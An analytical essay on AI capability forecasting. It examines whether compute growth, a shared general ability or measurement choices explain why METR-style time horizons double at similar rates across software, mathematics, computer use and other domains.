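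An exponent of 0.45 is too small for growth in training compute alone to have produced the software trend. With compute doubling every 5.2 months, the horizon would double every 11.5 months, but Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 6.8 months. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms, which would have to make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. This estimate agrees with an earlier one made by a different method, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

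In their theory, the speed of algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because experiments require it, and this makes the compute account much stronger. If training and experimental compute both grow at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to that of total research compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. When the theory includes human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

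Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to have a milder effect, slowing the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The disagreement is over how well researchers' effort can substitute for experiments.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues applied their theory to OpenAI's projections of its compute, which grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% software horizon reaches one month in 2029 on a simple extrapolation, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% success, the same milestone is delayed by seven years instead of four, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

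The delay could easily be longer, because the gains from compute in the two model families seemed to level off slightly at the top. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

These dates already look too late. Recent models are already completing some week-long tasks, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of one working week would grow to a working month in about seven months. The forecast uses the older trend, in which horizons double every seven months. It also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own development.

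There is now some evidence on that assumption. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The METR staff measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single ability scale that Epoch AI fits to models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. With models from all developers included, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold.

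Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

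If METR is right, growth in training compute does not determine the pace of progress even within one company. But companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Counting the extra compute separately attributes more of the acceleration to compute and less than half to AI. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments.

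### Self-driving as a partial test

Tesla's driving software has its own models, data and budget, and its horizon doubled only about every 20 months. If compute alone set the rate in every domain, and Tesla's training compute had grown about as fast as that of the language-model developers, the driving horizon should have doubled about as fast as the language models' horizons. Under the formula above, the exponent for driving would be only 0.3 if Tesla's compute doubled every six months. If it doubled only every 20 months, the exponent would be 1, and driving would fit the compute explanation well. Deciding between these two cases requires knowing how fast Tesla's compute grew.

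The slow rate has other possible explanations. Driving software has to react within a fraction of a second on a computer inside the car, so it can't take more time to be more reliable, as a reasoning model can. Safety requirements also delay releases. A constant delay would shift the trend line to the right without making it less steep, but testing may take longer as failures become rarer, which would flatten the line.

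Data could also be the limit. If a self-driving system fails once every 1,000 miles, collecting 100 failures to learn from takes 100,000 miles of driving. When it fails only once every 10,000 miles, collecting the same number takes a million. A language-model developer can instead generate practice problems and check the answers automatically, which is much harder to do for an unusual road junction.

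The volunteers' reports may also understate progress. Drivers take over when they are nervous or want a different route, not only when the software makes a mistake. Suppose they take over for these other reasons once every 240 minutes, while software errors fall from one every 60 minutes to one every 480. The time between errors has doubled three times, but the average time between all takeovers has risen only from 48 minutes to 160, which is less than two doublings. Measured progress would be slower still if drivers started trusting the system on harder roads.

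So the driving data rule out only a simple version of the compute explanation, in which every kind of AI improves at the same speed because chips are getting cheaper and more plentiful. The data are consistent with a version in which the exponent or the compute budget varies by domain, but that version does not predict equal doubling times.

### What would test the compute account?

A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test, and it may come soon. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that they will reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Under the illustrative formula, every doubling time would lengthen by a quarter, such as from four months to five. That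 change would be hard to detect given the usual errors in horizon estimates.

A larger slowdown would be easier to detect. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. They still have room to do so, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half at the end of 2025. If growth in training compute eventually fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for chip sales, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to seven months in every domain that depended on that compute. If software slowed down and mathematics did not, that would be evidence against the shared-compute account.

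How much we could learn about compute from a slowdown would also depend on its cause. A shortage of chips or electricity would reduce compute while leaving developers eager to hire researchers and buy data. A collapse in investment would cut all of these at once, so the effect of compute would be as hard to isolate as it has been during the boom.

Researchers could also compare models released at the same time with very different amounts of compute. Companies' total compute allows a crude version of this comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet in November 2026 a model from each company was at the top of the ECI. This suggests that a company can compensate for having a good deal less compute. But the totals include compute for serving customers, and Anthropic's spending has since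 grown faster than OpenAI's.

A single unusually large training run would be more informative. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, which beat AISI's cybersecurity trend, may have come from such a run. Todd also thinks its gains may have been greatest on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal. If both guesses are right, the same increase in compute lengthened some horizons more than others, as would happen if the exponents differed between domains.

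The most direct experiment would extend the comparison of model sizes to more domains. A developer could train several sizes of one model by the same method and run them all on software, mathematics, cybersecurity and computer-use tasks with good human baselines. The slope of log horizon against log compute would give an exponent for each domain without waiting for a slowdown.

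## Do models have one general ability, or many abilities trained at once?

Extra compute could lengthen horizons in many domains at once if it raised one ability that they all draw on. Benchmark scores are roughly what such an ability would produce. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories nearly as well as on those in the same category.

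In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in schoolchildren: those who did well in one subject tended to do well in other, unrelated subjects. He proposed that one ability, general intelligence, contributed to performance in all of them, and developed factor analysis to measure it. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that a single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. In AI models the figure is often higher.

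### Extracting a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that benchmarks with widely scattered scores don't count for more. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If models that score higher on one benchmark mostly score higher on the others too, all the weights are positive and the sum amounts to an overall score. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Factor analysis is similar, but it describes only the variation that the benchmarks share. A general factor is a single dimension, found by either method, that accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks.

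If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With many benchmarks, the share of variation explained by one factor is close to r, their average correlation. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models on 22 tests whose average correlation was 0.84. The formula gives a share of 85%, which is what Ilić found. The finding that one factor explains 85% of the variation therefore adds little to the average correlation.

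Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers use a check called parallel analysis. They run the same analysis on many random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than chance would usually produce.

Greg Burnham ran both analyses in late 2025 on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*). He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across its reasoning settings, and estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), with SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) at 0.23. Estimating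 missing scores this way may have enlarged the component somewhat, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks also have similar scores on the rest.

The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model acts step by step, including computer use, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

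OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, has a weight of 0.35 on Claudiness but is not among the twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight on the first component. Computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, may therefore depend less on general capability than mathematics or programming does. Gaps in the data could also have lowered OSWorld's weight on the first component.

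### Why a shared ability need not give a shared speed

Even a perfect general factor would not make doubling times equal. Suppose a single ability θ determines the horizon h in every domain:

log₂ h = c + b × θ

Here c sets how far ahead or behind a domain is, and b is the number of doublings that one more unit of ability produces. If one domain had b = 1 and another had b = 3, the second domain's horizon would double three times as fast. The two log horizons would still have a correlation of exactly 1 across models, because correlation does not depend on how steeply one quantity rises with the other.

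One ability could easily explain the hundredfold gaps between domains through different values of c, but it would explain similar doubling times only if the values of b were also similar. Factor analysis can't show whether they are, because it first rescales every column to have the same spread. The compute account has the same problem, since it works only if the exponents are similar.

### How Epoch AI puts every model on one scale

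The ECI takes a single ability as its starting point instead of testing for one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They model a score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the S-shaped curve used for time horizons, with an estimated difficulty in place of human time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

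Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks. The scale can therefore include both early models that would score zero on today's hard benchmarks and recent models that would get nearly everything right on the old ones.

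The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same after adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or after doubling them all and halving the slopes. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes only models with at least four scores.

Although the fit uses neither release dates nor human task times, the capability of the best models has risen fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year on the original paper's scale. Ho and colleagues found that a linear fit on capability explained 85% of the variation in METR's log horizons, with the horizon doubling for about every 0.19 units of capability. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Individual benchmarks explained less of the variation, with a median of 62%. Even though it tests programming, SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse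 than guessing the average would have, but few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a measured horizon.

The errors in the ECI's predictions resemble Claudiness. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a benchmark that requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

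Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software indices can show that a particular model is better at mathematics than at software, but they are a poor test of whether mathematics is advancing faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these two indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only each model's capability from its scores in that domain. If models were all improving unusually fast at mathematics, the general fit would largely account for this by giving the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, and the mathematics index would then rise at about the same speed as the general one.

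### Later models are better at everything

Much of the correlation between benchmarks could arise because models improve over time. Suppose twelve models, four released in each of three years, are scored on two unrelated skills, chess and cookery. Among models from the same year, chess scores don't predict cookery scores. But each year's models score 20 points higher on both skills than the previous year's, so the two scores are correlated across all twelve models.

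| Year | Model A (chess, cookery) | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 3 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any single year, chess and cookery skills are uncorrelated. Across all twelve models, their correlation is 0.73, but only because both skills improve over time. Epoch AI found the same median correlation, 0.73, for real benchmarks. A general factor would account for 86% of the variance in the two skills.

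Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover only recent models are more likely to rank them differently.

One remedy is to fit a trend line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlate the residuals, which measure how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. In the invented table, the residuals have zero correlation. Krakauer tried this on 19 real models and five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

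Krakauer again found a share of 77% among seven models released within a few months of each other, from April to September 2024. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component's share exceeds 58% about one time in twenty in random tables with seven models and five benchmarks. The share was about 92% for seven models from the previous year. Krakauer attributes the decline to growing specialisation among developers, but samples this small make the decline itself uncertain.

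Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, because the correlations left after subtracting the first component from the scores averaged −0.24. But they would average about −1/4 whether or not the abilities trade off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must sum to about zero, and positive remainders on some benchmarks must be offset by negative ones on others.

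A larger study broadly supports the finding that part of the general factor remains after adjusting for release date. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on each of twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the general factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the confidence interval for the fall ran from −5 to 33 percentage points. Parallel analysis still found exactly one factor.

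Models released on the same day can also differ greatly in size, since developers sell small, cheap versions alongside their best ones. A small model tends to be worse at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's parameter count.

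Together these results suggest that correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 remain among models of similar date or similar size. These correlations are too high for date alone to explain. They could still reflect developers' budgets rather than a single ability, because a developer with more money can afford better training in every skill.

### How many abilities are there?

Researchers disagreed about this from the start. In 2023, Ilić reported one factor, while *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues) reported three from 29 models and 27 tasks, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The average correlation between their tasks was only 0.56.

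The ADeLe Team, who develop a method for profiling AI abilities, attribute such disagreements to differences in the models and the tests. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the models being compared differ in it. It misses a skill that every model has or that none has, so the number of factors it finds can change as models improve. Most of Ilić's tests came from a single multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, while Burnell and colleagues used a much more varied set, including summaries, toxicity detection and arithmetic. Ilić had also removed tests on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly what guessing would give.

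How researchers treat scores can matter as much as which tests they choose. In Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance when the analysis used raw scores. After a correction for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns mainly aimed to separate ability from model size, but adding size to the corrected analysis barely changed this split. But when Zhu applied a similar correction to a different set of benchmarks, the first factor became larger.

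Both studies concern construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to. Zhu asked whether benchmarks of professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, measure anything that academic ones don't. The four professional benchmarks did not form their own factor. But when Zhu hid one of them and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors did better than a single average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The advantage was similar for the academic benchmarks, and it disappeared with some prediction methods, though those were less accurate overall. A single number evidently summarizes a model's scores well, but it leaves out some real information.

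In September 2026, researchers fitted a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one and included human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. A single scale can't fit both people and AI models, because most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. In the four-ability version, each benchmark draws on the abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

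| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models, September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | Above the average person, below experts | Reach a domain expert by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist | Pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
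| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | No results for recent models | None |

The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-axis version did. Some of that improvement probably came from the human test-takers and the puzzles, which one axis was bound to fit badly, so the improvement overstates how much the AI models differ from one another.

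The axes depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the cells in the table had a score, about six for each test-taker, and without further information, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and favoured fits in which each model improved on its predecessor. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four still placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models had not yet reached the average person in fluid intelligence.

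The forecast dates differ by axis mainly because AI models start from very different positions relative to people. These dates don't show that the abilities grow at different speeds, since each axis has its own arbitrary unit. The forecasting model does show that abilities following a single trend can be at very different distances from human performance, much as the time horizons do.

### Deep or contingent?

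Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates the scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so makes their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do it all anyway because customers want models with many capabilities.

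AI has at times looked like a collection of separately trained abilities, and at other times like one general ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The table of scores would look almost the same whether models have one general ability or many abilities trained at once. Suppose practice in one skill never helps with another, but a developer always spends 40% of its training budget on programming, 30% on mathematics and 30% on computer use. If the budget grows tenfold, so does the spending on each skill. Later models, and models from richer developers, would then be better at all three, and factor analysis would find one dominant factor.

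The doubling times could also match. Steady growth in the whole budget, like growth in compute, would lengthen every horizon exponentially, at similar rates in domains with similar exponents. In the deep world, similar values of b would also produce similar rates. Rough agreement would therefore be unsurprising in both worlds, though the rates need not be equal in either.

A possibility between these extremes is that models have many small abilities, and different tasks draw on overlapping sets of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that human test scores correlate for this reason. A mathematics problem and a legal question both require careful reading, so better reading would raise both scores. Cambridge Judge Business School, summarising research by the ADeLe group, reports that AI benchmarks often test abilities they were not designed to test, which would create overlaps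 of this kind. On this view, software and cybersecurity should progress at similar rates because they require many of the same abilities, while domains with little in common could progress at different rates.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, is stronger evidence. They would have less reason to buy such data if any improvement carried over to every domain. But Burnham notes that specialised training might generalise well, so the spending is not conclusive.

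Results from Burnell and colleagues gave an early hint that training can affect abilities differently. Among the 29 models they studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). A change in a single ability would not explain both differences. However, few customers want a model for its skill at predicting text, so developers had little reason to preserve that skill.

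Testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained on could help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. A model with a higher ECI should still do better on the task in the deep world, but ECI should be a poor guide in the contingent world, because no developer would have trained for that skill. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make surprising weaknesses seem more common than they are.

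EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, is a candidate. It uses a complex board game to test whether models can improve through experience, and initial results suggested that they struggle to. Poor scores alone would not count against the deep world, since the game might just be hard. It is more informative to compare each model's score with the score its ECI would predict, which Epoch AI now charts. If models with higher ECIs did no better, and the game was neither too easy nor too hard to tell them apart, that would be evidence for a separate ability.

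A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on others changes. If extra training in programming also lengthened the time horizons for mathematics and computer use, that would support the idea that models have one general ability. If only the programming horizon grew, developers would have to train models for each domain separately. The experiment would need a comparison model with the same total amount of training, so that a general benefit from more compute was not mistaken for transfer between skills.

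In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran a related experiment on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The models' rankings then agreed much more across benchmarks, and the table of scores became almost one-dimensional. Differences in preparation had evidently caused much of the earlier disagreement.

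This result partly fits the deep explanation, because the models that scored best on one test after preparing for it also tended to score best on the others after preparing for those. But every model still needed separate training for each benchmark. A model could therefore have a single underlying capacity to learn and still need training for each particular skill. In that case, a domain would progress at the common rate only while developers kept training models for it.

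## Does the way horizons are calculated make the rates look alike?

Growing compute, a general ability and parallel training in many skills would produce similar doubling times only if a gain in ability added about the same number of doublings in every domain. That number depends partly on the slope, the set of human times and the scale that researchers choose when they calculate horizons. Each choice could make different trends look alike or similar trends look different.

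### Horizons from a single percentage

Some benchmarks in METR's comparison of domains had only one public percentage score per model. For these, METR assumed the average β from its software suite, roughly 0.6, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted score matched the real one.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people an hour, and the best score rises from 50% to 80% in nine months. The log-odds of success then rise from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.6, that amounts to 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. If success in this domain really falls twice as steeply with task length, β is 1.2, and the same scores amount to only 1.2 doublings, or one every 7.8 months. When all the tasks are about equally long,

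true doubling time = reported doubling time × (true β / assumed β)

Using the same β in every domain can therefore make doubling times look similar. At β = 0.6, a rise from 20% to 80% on a benchmark of equally long tasks always counts as 4.6 doublings, whatever the subject. The doubling time is 2.6 months if the rise takes one year and 5.2 months if it takes two. Any such benchmark on which models make this rise in one to two years would have a doubling time within the two- to six-month range that METR found for programming, mathematics and science questions.

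The assumption matters much less when task lengths vary widely. METR's software tasks range from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings. A model with a horizon in the middle of that range solves almost all the much shorter tasks and almost none of the much longer ones, so its score is close to the share of tasks shorter than its horizon and depends little on β. When METR recalculated its software horizons from total scores alone, the results were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. But METR warns that errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

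METR also checked the shortcut on three other kinds of benchmark, and each time the approximate horizons grew faster than the detailed ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, the true β is much higher than the assumed 0.6, so the shortcut made the horizon of OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini appear much longer than those of earlier models, when it was only somewhat longer. For the AIME mathematics exams, METR attributes the difference mostly to a lack of early-2024 models in the approximate data, which is unrelated to the slope.

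On GPQA, a set of science questions, METR attributes the difference to the best models having a lower β. This is puzzling, because a lower β should lengthen the horizon of a model that scores above 50%, which would make the detailed trend the faster one. METR left out models with a β below 0.25, which may have removed some of the longest horizons from the detailed version.

These checks make the computer-use trend especially doubtful, because METR could not measure the slope, β, for those tasks. If the tasks were all about equally long, a reported doubling time of four months would really be two months at β = 0.3 and eight months at β = 1.2. Getting task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena and MATH is first on METR's list of experiments that would improve the comparison.

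### When length is a poor guide to difficulty

A horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark if more than half the models tested on it had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This excluded video understanding. On one video benchmark, GPT-4o's score fell by only 10% from the shortest clips to hour-long ones, and models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

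Other measures of a task's size can fail in the same way. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid for a job was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. On GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, the time humans took appeared to predict the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo well, but not that of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In contrast, β was fairly constant across models on METR's software suite, LiveCodeBench and the practice AIME papers, so a doubling time has a more consistent meaning for those benchmarks than for science questions.

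Office work would fail METR's test because the slope Mertens and colleagues measured for it is only 0.08 per doubling of task length. They also fitted separate curves for 22 groups of occupations, and even the steepest, for personal care and service, had a slope of 0.12. In about half the groups, they could not distinguish the slope from zero.

With slopes this flat, small differences between them produce large differences in doubling times. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across occupations. If the log-odds rose at the overall rate in every group, the doubling time would be 2.8 months in management, 1.8 in business and finance, and 1.4 in office and administrative support. Models would seem to be improving twice as fast at office support as at management, even though they had improved equally at both.

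METR's exclusion rule removes the domains with flat slopes, whose doubling times are among the most likely to differ from the rest. The rule is sensible, but it makes the remaining doubling times look more alike.

Success rates can also improve at very different speeds in domains with similar doubling times. Multiplying β by the number of doublings a year gives the annual rise in the log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. For software, with β = 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the rise is 1.7, so the odds of success grow about fivefold a year. With the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from the same software data, the odds grow about 2.5-fold. For office work, they grow only 1.4-fold a year, even though the doubling time is shorter, at 2.7 months.

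The slope can also vary within one domain. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's software data with a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. They found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A domain would seem to advance unusually fast while its models were passing through such a flat stretch.

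The flat stretch barely affects the overall software trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's latent ability without converting it to human time. When they scaled the plot to match METR's chart as closely as possible, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996). But they see no reason for the same relationship to hold beyond 30 hours, where METR's old suite had no tasks.

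### Other curves and other definitions

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there can make the whole fit flatter. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This reduced the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, so it fell below 50% at a shorter task length.

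Other reasonable changes shorten the same horizon further:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap human times at eight hours | About 10–11 hours |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Correct for random errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Use only non-public tasks and correct for random errors | 5.3 hours |

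Most of these changes lower the newest models' horizons more than older models', so they also lengthen the doubling time, but only modestly. Lowering a horizon from 12 hours to 5.3 removes 1.2 doublings, while METR's rate since 2024 gives about eight doublings in two years. If only the last model's horizon changed by that much, the average doubling time between the first and last models would rise from 2.9 months to 3.4. A line fitted through all the models would change less.

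METR also tried several other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that many curves still give horizons that grow exponentially.

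Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four trend models fitted METR's data about equally well but produced very different forecasts. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore describe several years of progress well without being the only reasonable trend to extrapolate.

Changing the definition of a horizon has a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another reanalysis of METR's data, defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the human baseliners. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

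The difference arises because people also fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose the human log-odds of success fall by b with each doubling of task length, while the model's fall by β. If the model's ability rises by one unit, the point where the two curves cross moves by 1/(β − b) doublings of task length, while the 50% horizon moves by 1/β. With β = 0.6 and b = 0.43, the crossing point moves about 3.5 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is enough to explain the gap between 6.8 and 1.9 months. Most of the cross-domain estimates use a fixed success rate, so the use of a crossing point does not explain their similarity. But it does show that a doubling time such as "every four months" depends on how the horizon is defined as well as on AI progress.

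### Errors in the human times

If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. For example, METR divided all the OSWorld times by 0.72 to allow for people's failures, which made them nearly 40% longer but didn't affect the growth rate.

An error that varies with task length does change the growth rate. Suppose

true time = k × (recorded time)^γ

where k is a constant and γ describes how the error changes with length. Taking logarithms gives

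log₂(true time) = log₂ k + γ × log₂(recorded time)

Each recorded doubling is then really γ doublings, so

true doubling time = recorded doubling time / γ

If γ is 0.8, for example, a recorded doubling time of four months is really five.

For the mathematics horizons, METR divided the AIME times by a strong student's chance of answering correctly. This one choice raised the ratio between the longest and shortest question times from about five to almost fifty.

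Dividing by the success rate stretched the range of task lengths by a factor of about 2.4 on a logarithmic scale. Without this step, the doubling time for contest mathematics would be roughly seven months instead of three, somewhat longer than METR's range of two to six months. The division may well give a better measure of difficulty, but Kwa and colleagues did not apply it to software. They used the times of successful attempts, so the mathematics and software rates are based on different definitions of task length.

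Estimates of how long people take to fix bugs may have distorted the rate for bug-fixing. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, may underestimate a contractor's time by a larger factor on the easier tasks.

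This could explain most of the gap. Suppose, for example, that a newcomer needs half an hour to learn the code before starting any fix. A five-minute fix then takes 35 minutes, and a four-hour fix takes four and a half hours. The longer fix now takes less than eight times as long as the shorter one, instead of 48 times. Over that range γ is about 0.53, which would turn a doubling time of 70 days into one of about 130.

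Even random errors can make progress look too fast. When people's estimates of task length are noisy, the longest recorded times tend to be too long and the shortest too short. The recorded times are therefore more spread out than the true ones, which has much the same effect as a γ below 1. METR found in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts were within about threefold of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates were within fourfold.

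The size of this effect depends on the range of task lengths. The errors METR found in its expert estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings. If a benchmark's true task lengths had the same standard deviation, half the variance in recorded times would be error, and the recorded doubling time would be about half the true one (γ ≈ 0.5). If the lengths were spread evenly over METR's 17 doublings, γ would be about 0.9, even if every human time were an estimate. Benchmarks with a narrow range of task lengths and estimated human times are therefore likely to make progress look faster than it is.

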